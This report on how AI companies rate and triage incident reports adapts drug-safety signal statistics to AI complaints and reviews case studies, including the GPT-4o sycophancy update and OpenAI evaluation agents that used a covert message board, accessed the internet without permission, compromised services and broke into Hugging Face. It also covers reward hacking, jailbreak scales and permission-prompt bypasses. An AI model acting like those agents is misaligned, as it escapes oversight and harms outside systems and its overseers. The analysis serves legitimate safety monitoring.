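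The tracks sort cases by how soon OpenAI can publish them, regardless of how much harm they did. If a model concealed a trivial mistake during training, staff might have everything they need to publish within days. If a model broke into a hospital's computers, staff would have to work with the hospital and close the security hole before publishing details. The second case is far worse but would probably take the slowest track, so anyone who used the tracks as a severity scale could rank the two cases in the wrong order.

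The framework is still useful for accountability, because the first two tracks have deadlines and OpenAI favours disclosure even when unsure how significant a case is. But it does little for the parent who reports the self-harm reply, because a user's complaint enters the process only if an employee recognises it as possible misalignment and flags it.

### Google's rewards

Google's AI reward programme, which began in October 2025, covers flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is essential. Payments depend on the type of attack and the importance of the product. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 in a standard one. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either, and up to $10,000 in less important products. Bonuses can raise the maximum to $30,000, according to Infosecurity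 Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

Google's reward amounts form a rough severity ranking that differs from Microsoft's. In flagship products, Google pays more for reports of attacks that change a victim's data than for those that steal it, while Microsoft rates stealing data and acting on the victim's behalf equally. Google pays at most $5,000 for model theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, but Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model Critical. Rewards also reflect how much a company wants researchers to look for a problem, so these differences do not prove that the companies disagree about harm.

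Google leaves content problems to its products' feedback channels. Its earlier criteria for AI reports also excluded harm that was already possible without AI, such as a model finding a flaw in open-source software that existing analysis tools could find, or answering a harmful question whose answer was already online (Google, 2023).

### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic closed its separate vulnerability disclosure programme on 7 May 2026 and moved new reports to its public bug bounty. The bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code and excludes problems with the model's answers. Anthropic promises in the policy to acknowledge reports within three business days, but the policy contains no severity scale.

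Some of its rules would apply to the deleted files if the agent were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In one mode, Claude Code can change any file in its working folder without asking each time. If other software then runs the changed files, Anthropic holds the user who enabled that mode responsible and does not treat this as a vulnerability. A triager would therefore need to know which mode the three users had chosen.

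The May policy also says that Anthropic is working on a general fix for bypasses of the permission prompt that appears before Claude Code runs a command. Until the fix is ready, the company will probably close reports of such flaws as duplicates. That is reasonable for a bounty program, since engineers already know about the underlying problem, but it could be a mistake in triage. If three users report losing files, their reports may be the first evidence that a known flaw is doing damage.

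Anthropic has also run invitation-only bounties on its model safeguards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* records that in May 2025 it replaced one of these programs with another that tested the filters on Claude Opus 4. The company also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public platforms if they elicited information on biological threats.

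### Proposed common scales

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
2. How many kinds of target or task does it work on?
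3. How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
4. How easily can an attacker find out about it?

The sum determines a provisional level from CJS-0 (Informational) to CJS-4 (Critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it. If the answer to the first question is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

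Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time would have been severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A CJS rating can therefore become outdated even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same. Adding the four scores treats ranked categories as measurements, which critics also object to in the CVSS formula.

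OWASP's AIVSS extends CVSS to AI agents. Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security* describes an early version that added metrics for an agent's autonomy, manipulation of its goals and risks from several agents working together. Version 0.8 appeared in March 2026. OWASP intends the scores to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. Like CVSS, AIVSS mainly measures security risk, so it would suit the mail leak much better than the dosage error.

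MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The scores build on a classification by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and a related view of the data distinguishes ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights. A scale like this can compare the self-harm reply with the deleted files, which none of the companies' public scales can do. But it rates incidents that have already happened, so the nine wrong drug doses would have no known harm to score until someone took one.

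The table shows what each scheme measures.

| Scheme | What it rates | Main dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft bug bar, security | Attacks on AI products | Attacker's gain, user interaction, confidentiality of the data | Low to Critical |
| Microsoft bug bar, content | Harmful output | Detail, public availability, type of interaction | In or out of scope |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Abuse and safety flaws | Type of problem, reproducibility, material harm | Rejection or a reward of up to $7,500 |
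| OpenAI incident response plan | Possible safety incidents | Not published | Internal severity rating |
| OpenAI misalignment framework | Cases flagged by employees | Readiness for disclosure | One of three tracks |
| Google AI reward programme | Attacks and abuse | Type of attack, importance of the product | Reward of up to $30,000 with bonuses |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Scope, reproducibility | Reward or closure |
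| Anthropic CJS draft | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | Attacker's gain and ease of use | CJS-0 to CJS-4 |
| OWASP AIVSS | Security risks of AI agents | CVSS metrics and agent-specific factors | Numerical score |
| MIT harm scores | AI incidents | Harm caused | 1 to 5 |

None of these schemes appears to have a published test of whether different assessors reach the same result. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* reports that some of the AIVSS weights are still being validated. MIT added measurable criteria to its scale to make assessments more objective, which should help, but its description of the scale reports no test of agreement. The disagreement among CVSS assessors is a reason for caution. Microsoft's bar may produce more agreement because assessors have fewer questions to answer.

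### Whether to rate harmful content

The best reason to leave content unrated is that harm can depend on who is asking, a problem the DEF CON judges encountered. A fixed level for a whole category would be too high for some users and too low for others. Microsoft cites context as a reason to judge each case individually and describes the area as still developing. A published level could also make a rating look more certain than it is.

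An unrated report has no rank. A triager at Microsoft may have to choose between the self-harm reply, which the bar does not rate, and a Moderate flaw that reveals whether a record was in a training set. If the ticketing system sorts by severity, the reply may end up at the bottom or in a separate queue that people check less often. Staff can move it up by hand, but each of them will then apply their own standard, which colleagues cannot see or correct.

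Microsoft rates security flaws even though their severity also depends on context. It bases the level on a fact about the case, such as how confidential the stolen data is. Staff could rate content similarly, by asking whether the user was a child, whether anyone is in danger now and whether the answer encouraged a specific act. When they do not know these facts, they could give a provisional level and change it later.

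The CJS draft shows that a company can grade at least one kind of harmful output. Its main test is what the output adds to existing tools, which resembles the rules of OpenAI and Google on information that is already available. This test works for instructions on how to attack a computer or make a weapon, but it fails for the self-harm reply because a message urging a child to self-harm may contain no new information. The danger comes from the encouragement and the child's state of mind, so a scale based only on new capabilities would rate the reply close to zero, as CVSS does.

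The argument from context is therefore a good objection to giving each category one fixed level, but a weak objection to rating individual reports. A company could test individual ratings by having several staff members separately rate the same closed content reports. If their ratings differed widely, the company would need to improve the questions before using the ratings to order a queue.

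## Finding a pattern across many reports

Severity scales apply to one report at a time, but staff can only recognise some failures by comparing many reports. Drug regulators do this with disproportionality analysis, in which they check whether a problem makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others. An AI company can use the same method, with model versions in place of drugs and complaint types in place of side effects.

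### Two measures of disproportionality

The calculation starts from four counts. In this invented example, a company has 42,000 reports, each counted once.

| | Dosage errors | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | A = 12 | B = 1,988 | 2,000 |
| Other versions | C = 40 | D = 39,960 | 40,000 |

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the first measure on British drug reports. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the problem's share of reports about one product by its share of reports about all the others:

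PRR = [A ÷ (A + B)] ÷ [C ÷ (C + D)]

Here it is 0.6% ÷ 0.1% = 6. Evans and colleagues counted a pair of drug and reaction as a signal if it had at least 3 cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the product and the problem were unrelated. With N for all reports, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a consultation draft, gives the formula as:

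χ² = (AD − BC)² × N ÷ [(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

In the example, AD − BC is 400,000 and chi-squared is 38.5. The pair easily meets all three conditions. The agency adopted almost the same thresholds but called them empirical because there is no agreed standard.

The second measure, the information component (IC), compares the observed number of cases, O, with the expected number, E:

IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)], where E = (A + B)(A + C) ÷ N

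An IC of 0 means the problem is as common as expected, and each further point means roughly a doubling of that ratio. The added halves pull the result towards zero when there are few cases. In the example, E is 2,000 × 52 ÷ 42,000 = 2.48, so the IC is log₂(12.5 ÷ 2.98) = 2.1.

Analysts usually treat the IC as a signal when the lower end of its 95% interval is above zero. *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, a study of cancer drugs, calculates the lower end as IC − 3.3 × (O + 0.5)^(−0.5) − 2 × (O + 0.5)^(−1.5). For the 12 dosage errors, the lower end is 1.1.

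The IC can also be calculated when a problem is entirely new. If no other version has produced a dosage error, C is zero and the PRR requires division by zero. (The European system enters 99.9 instead.) Three cases on the new version and none elsewhere would give an IC of 2.4, with a lower end of 0.4.

### Eight copies of one post

Suppose 8 of the 12 reports are copies of one viral post. Staff could count the eight as a single case, which leaves five reports, or exclude them because nobody can confirm the original, which leaves four.

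| Treatment of the eight copies | Cases | PRR | Chi-squared | IC | Lower end of IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all eight | 12 | 6.0 | 38.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Count them as one | 5 | 2.5 | 4.04 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Leave them out | 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

With the copies merged, the pair barely passes the common threshold, and only if chi-squared is calculated without Yates's correction, which lowers it to allow for small counts. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) states the threshold with the correction. The correction reduces 38.5 to 34.6, which is still a signal, but it reduces 4.04 to 2.8, which is not. Five independent reports of wrong doses would still justify testing the model directly, but they are poor evidence that the new version is worse than the others.

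Drug safety staff use software to find duplicate reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *vigiMethods* describes a program called vigiMatch that compares pairs of records, adding points for details that match and subtracting points for those that don't. The program flags pairs that score above a threshold based on confirmed duplicates and random pairs.

An AI company has to distinguish copies of one report from repeated failures. Suppose someone posts a screenshot of a model giving a wrong dose. If eight people submit that screenshot, the company has one case. If they instead ask the model the same question and each get a wrong dose, they have reproduced the failure eight times, although the post prompted them all to check. Session identifiers would usually show which happened.

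### Why the ratio is not a rate of harm

The PRR compares shares of reports, so it also depends on the number of reports about other problems. If engineers repaired an unrelated fault and the new version's total fell from 2,000 reports to 1,000, the same 12 dosage errors would give a ratio of 12. If a new version doubled every kind of complaint, the ratio for each kind would be 1. Cutroneo and colleagues report that disproportionality measures correlate only weakly to moderately with the relative risks found in clinical and epidemiological studies.

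Drug regulators accept this weakness because they usually do not know how many people take a drug, as *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* explains. AI companies, by contrast, can count conversations. Suppose the new version handled 6 million medical conversations and the other versions handled 10 million. The new version then has 2 dosage reports per million conversations and the others have 4, so the new version has the lower reporting rate despite its PRR of 6. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating exposure and harm separately because otherwise a more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one.

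For the coding decline, the company should likewise divide each version's thumbs-downs by the number of coding answers it gave. This rate still measures complaints rather than failures, since few users press the button.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) works out when a group's over-representation in reports implies more harm. Suppose a group's share of the reports is β times its share of all users. If the group files at most b times as many reports per harmful event as the whole population, its risk is at least β ÷ b times the average.

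If 5% of medical conversations are in the language in which the nine users received wrong doses, we would expect about 5% of wrong-dose reports to be in that language too. Nine reports are few, but even after a correction for checking 50 languages, they are hard to reconcile with a true share below about 46%, or nine times the expected 5%. If speakers of the language were four times as likely as other users to report errors, their risk would still be more than twice the average. Chance is therefore a poor explanation if the nine users reported independently and staff did not select the cases because of the language.

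### Publicity

News coverage can multiply reports of problems with a product that has not changed. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the side-effect reports that followed. The national centre received an average of 6 a month before any coverage, about 26 a month around the time of three newspaper and online articles, and 79 a month around the time of four television items.

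Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Reports of dizziness, which the items did not mention, also rose, from 0.2 to 7 a month. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects are more likely to notice symptoms or blame them on the drug.

AI failures differ in that a wrong dose in a transcript is wrong whatever the user expected. A news story may also prompt people to check old answers and find real errors. Reports that follow publicity can therefore be good evidence that a failure exists but a poor measure of whether it has become more common. Staff can calculate the ratio separately for the period before the story appeared.

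They can also calculate it separately for each kind of reporter. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, searched 20.7 million American drug reports for osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. For tenofovir disoproxil, an antiretroviral drug that was the subject of mass litigation, the reporting odds ratio (a measure similar to the PRR) was 157.9. Lawyers submitted 84.5% of the cases. In reports from health professionals alone, the ratio was 6.33, which is still high, so litigation seems to have greatly exaggerated the signal but not created all of it.

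Public databases of AI incidents can also influence the press coverage they draw on. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud a default business model. The Guardian published an article on it four days later. The paper treats incident counts as a noisy signal instead of a direct measure of harm.

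### One complaint that hides another

Many reports about one problem can hide another, an effect called masking. If users dislike the new version's tone and send 18,000 complaints about it, the version's total reports rise from 2,000 to 20,000. The 12 dosage errors are now 0.06% of its reports and the PRR falls from 6 to 0.6, even though the model gives the same wrong doses as before.

Masking can also come from the comparison group. If an older version had a dosage scandal that produced 400 extra reports, dosage errors would make up 440 of 40,400 reports on the other versions, and the new version's ratio would fall to 0.55.

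Qi and colleagues measured the effect in their drug data. They chose 34 drugs with no plausible link to osteonecrosis, so their ratios should have been around 1. All 34 ratios were below 1, with a median of 0.16, because a few drugs accounted for so many of the cases. When they removed reports on those few drugs, the estimates for the others rose about 2.35-fold.

Cutroneo and colleagues also recommend repeating the calculation without the reports that may be causing the problem. An AI company could do this automatically for each of its largest groups of complaints. It should also exclude unexplained thumbs-downs from the totals, because they can never count as dosage errors and only dilute the ratio.

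### False alarms

A company that compares 50 versions and products on 100 types of complaint has 5,000 pairs to test. Even if nothing is wrong, chi-squared will reach 4 in about 4.6% of pairs. In roughly half of those, the complaint will be more common than expected, so the company will get about 114 false alarms. The conditions on the ratio and the number of cases remove some of them.

Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests, so 5% becomes 0.001% and chi-squared has to reach about 19.5. The original 12 reports would pass, but the five independent ones would not. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* adds a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to the three usual conditions. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the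 flagged pairs, so it misses fewer real problems than the Bonferroni correction.

Repeated checks add to the problem, because a pair tested every week has many chances to cross the threshold by luck. Dai and colleagues offer tests that remain valid however often staff check the results. One works like a series of bets that the next report will come from a particular group. If the group is not over-represented, the bets should not make money on average, so large winnings are evidence that the group is over-represented.

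The researchers tried the method on past US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The betting test compared 29 groups by age and sex. It would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Correcting for testing many groups delayed detection only slightly. But they already knew that myocarditis was the right condition to examine, and they have not tried the method on language models.

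A statistically real signal may also reflect a problem that is already known. Evans and colleagues applied their thresholds to 15 new drugs with many reports and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease and 17% needed further evaluation. An AI company should expect a similar mixture, with many signals reflecting limitations it has already documented. As with expected drug reactions, staff can rank these lower unless the known problem has become more common or more dangerous.

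### vigiRank

Disproportionality treats a one-line report and a detailed case history as equal. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre built vigiRank, a statistical model that also considers the quality of the reports, to decide which pairs of drug and reaction its staff should assess first. It has five predictors:

- informative reports: how many reports are nearly complete, with details such as the dose, the patient's age and the time until the reaction;
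- recent reports: how many arrived in the last three years;
- disproportionality: whether the reaction is over-represented, either overall or within a subgroup;
- narrative text: how many reports describe the case in free text;
- geographic spread: in how many countries the reaction is over-represented.

The model transforms these values, multiplies each by a weight and converts the sum into a probability. Each additional report of the same kind adds less to the score, so a very large series does not automatically rank first. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) gives a fictional example of eight reports, three of them informative, that scores 0.19. A pair with only disproportionality scores 0.023, and the highest possible score is 0.34.

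The centre fitted vigiRank to 264 safety signals that European regulators had investigated and 5,280 random drug-reaction pairs with no known connection. It used only reports up to the end of 2004, when most of the signals were still emerging. Given one real signal and one random pair, vigiRank ranked the real signal higher 77.5% of the time. Disproportionality alone did so 73.6% of the time, and counting reports did so 70.7% of the time, so vigiRank was only a modest improvement on either method.

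The developers also tried predictors that seem closer to proof, such as whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug. The final model excludes these, possibly because reporters record them unreliably. The amount of information in a report was more useful, even though the model does not check whether that information suggests the drug was the cause.

Caster and colleagues then tested vigiRank in ordinary use. Staff assessed the 194 pairs with the highest scores, and 6 of them (3.1%) became confirmed signals. When the centre used disproportionality, between 2009 and 2013, 19 of 1,592 assessments (1.2%) led to confirmed signals. The difference was statistically significant, but two fewer signals would have lowered vigiRank's rate to 2.1%. The comparison also favoured vigiRank because staff assessed only its highest-scoring pairs, whereas they had previously assessed every pair that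 crossed a threshold for the first time.

All five predictors have plausible counterparts for AI failures.

| Predictor | Possible counterpart | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Informative reports | Reports with a transcript, version and settings | Automatic logging makes reports complete regardless of the reporter's care |
| Recent reports | Reports since the last update | An old fault may only now have reached many users |
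| Disproportionality | Over-representation by version, language or product | Rates per conversation are often better |
| Narrative text | A written description instead of a click | Language models can produce long descriptions cheaply |
| Geographic spread | Separate countries, deployers or accounts | A viral post also spreads across countries |

Nobody appears to have tested whether these predictors work on model failures. Copying vigiRank's weights would be unwise, since Caster and colleagues consider refitting the model to the new database the approach most likely to succeed. To refit it, a company would need a few hundred past faults that engineers had confirmed, along with the reports that arrived before anyone recognised those faults.

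The choice of counterpart can also reverse a result. The nine reports of the dosage error would score well for geographic spread because they came from four countries. If the company measured spread by language instead, they would get the worst possible score because they were all in one language, even though that is the best clue to the cause.

### Grouping complaints by meaning

All these calculations assume that someone has already labelled each report. Drug safety staff use a standard medical vocabulary, but AI users describe failures in their own words. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that analysis across many incidents needs a common taxonomy and reporting system, and describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

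Software can propose groups where no taxonomy exists. A typical process has four steps:

1. Remove personal details and separate messages that contain several complaints.
2. Use an embedding model to convert each complaint into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Group the complaints whose numbers are close together.
4. Have a person read a sample from each group and name the problem.

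Grouping reports by meaning can connect "it doubled my mum's tablets" with "wrong amount of insulin", which have no words in common. Staff could also include complaints that users make to the model during a conversation.

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) applies the idea to the AI Incident Database, where experts had to decide by hand which of more than 3,000 reports described the same incident. According to the paper, this manual work becomes a bottleneck as reports accumulate, and different people may classify them inconsistently. The database's news stories and other edited accounts are longer and clearer than most support tickets, so a method that works on them may do worse on user complaints.

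Reports with similar meanings can also describe different failures. "It won't tell me the dose" and "it told me the wrong dose" are close in subject, but the first describes a refusal and the second a dangerous answer. An embedding model may work less well in some languages. If it handles the language of the nine dosage-error reports badly, much as the assistant did, it could scatter them across several groups, and the company would miss the pattern.

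### Groups with several causes

A group that mixes causes can hide a signal. Suppose the software puts the dosage errors in a group called "wrong medical numbers", together with complaints about unit conversion that make up 1% of reports on every version. The group has 32 of the new version's 2,000 reports and 440 of the other versions' 40,000. Its ratio is 1.45, which is below the threshold, although the ratio for dosage errors alone is still 6. Groups that are too narrow can also hide a signal. If the software split the 12 dosage errors into six groups of two, no group would reach the minimum of three cases.

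Drug regulators have this problem even with trained staff and a standard vocabulary. In the American database, the term "osteonecrosis" covers cases in the jaw, the hip and other bones, which different drugs cause. Qi and colleagues used other details in the reports to identify 9,804 of the 33,964 as probable jaw cases, and removed them. Of the 47 drugs that first appeared as signals, only 27 passed both a check for jaw cases and a check using only health professionals' reports.

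The reports of deleted files could easily form such a group. One user's agent may have misread an instruction, another's may have followed instructions in a hostile document, and a third user may have given permission in an earlier session and forgotten. The complaints would look almost identical. Faults can also overlap in time, as they did in the Anthropic case described in the next section, so fixing one reduces the complaints without ending them.

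Staff can look for multiple causes within a group of reports by dividing it by version, language, product and tool, and checking whether the failure is concentrated in one part. Reading a random sample reliably finds only common causes. A sample of 20 reports will almost certainly include an example of a cause that accounts for a quarter of the group, but has a 36% chance of missing one that accounts for 5%.

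Dividing the reports in many ways also makes false alarms more likely. If staff define a new group because its reports seem to cluster on one version, those reports are not independent evidence that the version is at fault. The company should settle the definition first, then test it on reports that arrive afterwards. If the failure is too dangerous to wait for more reports, the company should instead rerun the saved conversations on that version and the one it is being compared with.

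## Early signs of serious failures in deployed models

Companies rarely publish what users told them before the company found a fault. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of this information for three declines in product quality, and OpenAI has also described the warnings it had before its agents broke into Hugging Face. These accounts come from the companies at fault, but they contain enough dates to compare when each problem began, when people noticed it and when engineers understood it.

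### Claude's decline in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. A blog post from 9 September, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), lists "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

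One of the three faults began on 5 August, when it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. It worsened from 29 August and affected 16% of those requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. The other two began in late August, so all three overlapped. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It had found earlier complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

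Suppose 12% of answers disappoint users in an ordinary week, about the share of ChatGPT conversations that showed dissatisfaction in the *DRIFT* data. A fault that spoils 0.8% of answers at random would raise the total to about 12.7%, which could easily be an ordinary fluctuation, while one that spoils 16% would raise it to about 26%.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls protect users, but they also limited engineers' access to users' conversations and kept them from seeing the examples they needed.

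One of the faults, in the code that finds the most likely next words, was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on unrelated factors such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers finally wrote a short program that triggered the underlying bug and gave the program to the algorithm's developers.

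The Sonnet 4 fault lasted a month, until 4 September, according to the status notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). On 8 September, Anthropic announced that it had resolved two issues and was still watching for complaints about Opus 4.1. Four days later, it found that one of the two had also affected Opus 3, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). Users were right that something was wrong, but their complaints did not show how many faults there were or which models had them.

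### Claude Code in March and April 2026

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a similar episode, in which symptoms depended on when people used Claude Code and which features they used. This time, three changes to the product around the model caused the problems. The dates and explanations in the table come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

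| Change | Introduced | Fixed | What users noticed | Why Anthropic missed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April (34 days) | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Deletion of old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April (15 days) | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
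| Limits on the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April (4 days) | Worse code | Several weeks of testing showed no decline |

The deletion fault shows how one cause can produce complaints that seem unrelated. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that its reasons for an edit remain available to it. Engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing it on every later turn. This also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why other users complained that their usage limits ran out too quickly.

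Software that groups reports by meaning would probably separate "it keeps forgetting" from "my limit ran out". Staff could have connected the two complaints by checking how long each session had been idle, but only if the reports included that detail or the company had logged it.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Even after complaints arrived, engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later repeated the automated review with all the relevant code available, its newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

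The length limits in the system prompt capped final responses at 100 words unless the task required more. Engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to check whether the limits did any harm. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately. That evaluation could detect the fault, but Anthropic had not included it in the tests before launch.

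Complaints can be persistent and justified even when no bug caused them. Anthropic chose the lower reasoning setting as a trade-off and explained it in the product. When users complained, the company first added notices about how to change the setting, but most people kept the default. It then reversed the decision.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, before two of the three changes were made, and at first neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It credits users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online with enabling it to find and fix the problems. The company did not publish those reports or say how many vaguer reports concerned the same faults, so outsiders cannot measure how much the detail helped.

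The clicks that users left without explanation during the decline in coding quality are much weaker evidence. Staff could ask some of those users for permission to open their sessions, then look for a setting or feature that the bad answers share.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

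The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem from its monitoring, which included user feedback. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI recognised this fault in about three days, while Anthropic needed weeks to explain its two declines. Flattery was probably easier to notice because it could appear in almost any conversation without a rare setting to trigger it.

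User ratings helped cause GPT‑4o's sycophancy. During training, a model learns to produce answers that score well on several reward signals, and OpenAI had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

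The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including changes to how the model used memory. Restoring the old version removed all of them at once, which confirmed that the update was at fault but not how much each change had contributed.

A company that watches only its thumbs-down rate could miss a failure like this or mistake it for an improvement. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results seemed to show that people liked it. The company could also miss the self-harm reply, because a distressed teenager may have found the chatbot sympathetic and clicked thumbs-up.

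Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although their hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy. It gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

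OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when user tests look good. Such a rule could have stopped this update, but it could also stop good ones. OpenAI has not published how often testers' unease was unfounded. Even its own records may contain too few cases to show this, since it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

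### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal evaluation, so ordinary users could not have reported them. The case is still relevant to triage because different people at OpenAI had different parts of the evidence. In its technical report, OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's shorter summary used the stronger "should" instead of "could", according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

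The main warnings came in this order:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to an evaluation and decided that they did not need to stop it.
- 5 July: another alert followed the failure of an internal service. Staff found that agents had compromised it, closed the security holes they knew of and let evaluations resume on 7 July.
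- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- 19 July: a further alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its own agents to the break-in.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident were not aware of the message board or its significance, although a team had seen such activity in May. The leaders could treat the incident as a security fault that engineers had fixed. A shared record of all three internal warnings would have made it easier to see that agents kept getting around their restrictions, whichever vulnerability they used.

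Only one of these warnings, the announcement on 16 July, came from outside, and it came after the compromise of Hugging Face's systems, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI staff confirmed the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, which showed that both investigations had found the same credentials and the same outside account.

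People outside OpenAI had seen related behaviour earlier. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that moderators of DSEwiki began deleting the agents' pages in June. No legal reporting category clearly covered the takeover of the wiki. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. This could have served as an early warning if someone had passed it to a team that knew about the message board inside the company.

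As with GPT-4o, the misconduct came with good scores. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models sometimes received rewards in training after using unauthorised methods. In a separate case, described in Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), the model that graded an agent's work did not consistently flag the agent's misconduct. That case was one of 19 that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

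### Six candidate signs

The four cases suggest six signs that a triager could look for. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Specific detail | Claude Code, where reproducible examples led to the causes; OpenAI's agents, where staff had logs | A trivial finding can come with an excellent write-up, as in the system prompt leak |
| Persistence | Both Anthropic cases; repeated alerts about OpenAI's agents | An unpopular design choice or news coverage can also keep complaints coming |
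| Independent reporters | Probably both Anthropic cases, though neither postmortem counts distinct people | Users who read the same post may all start looking for the same fault |
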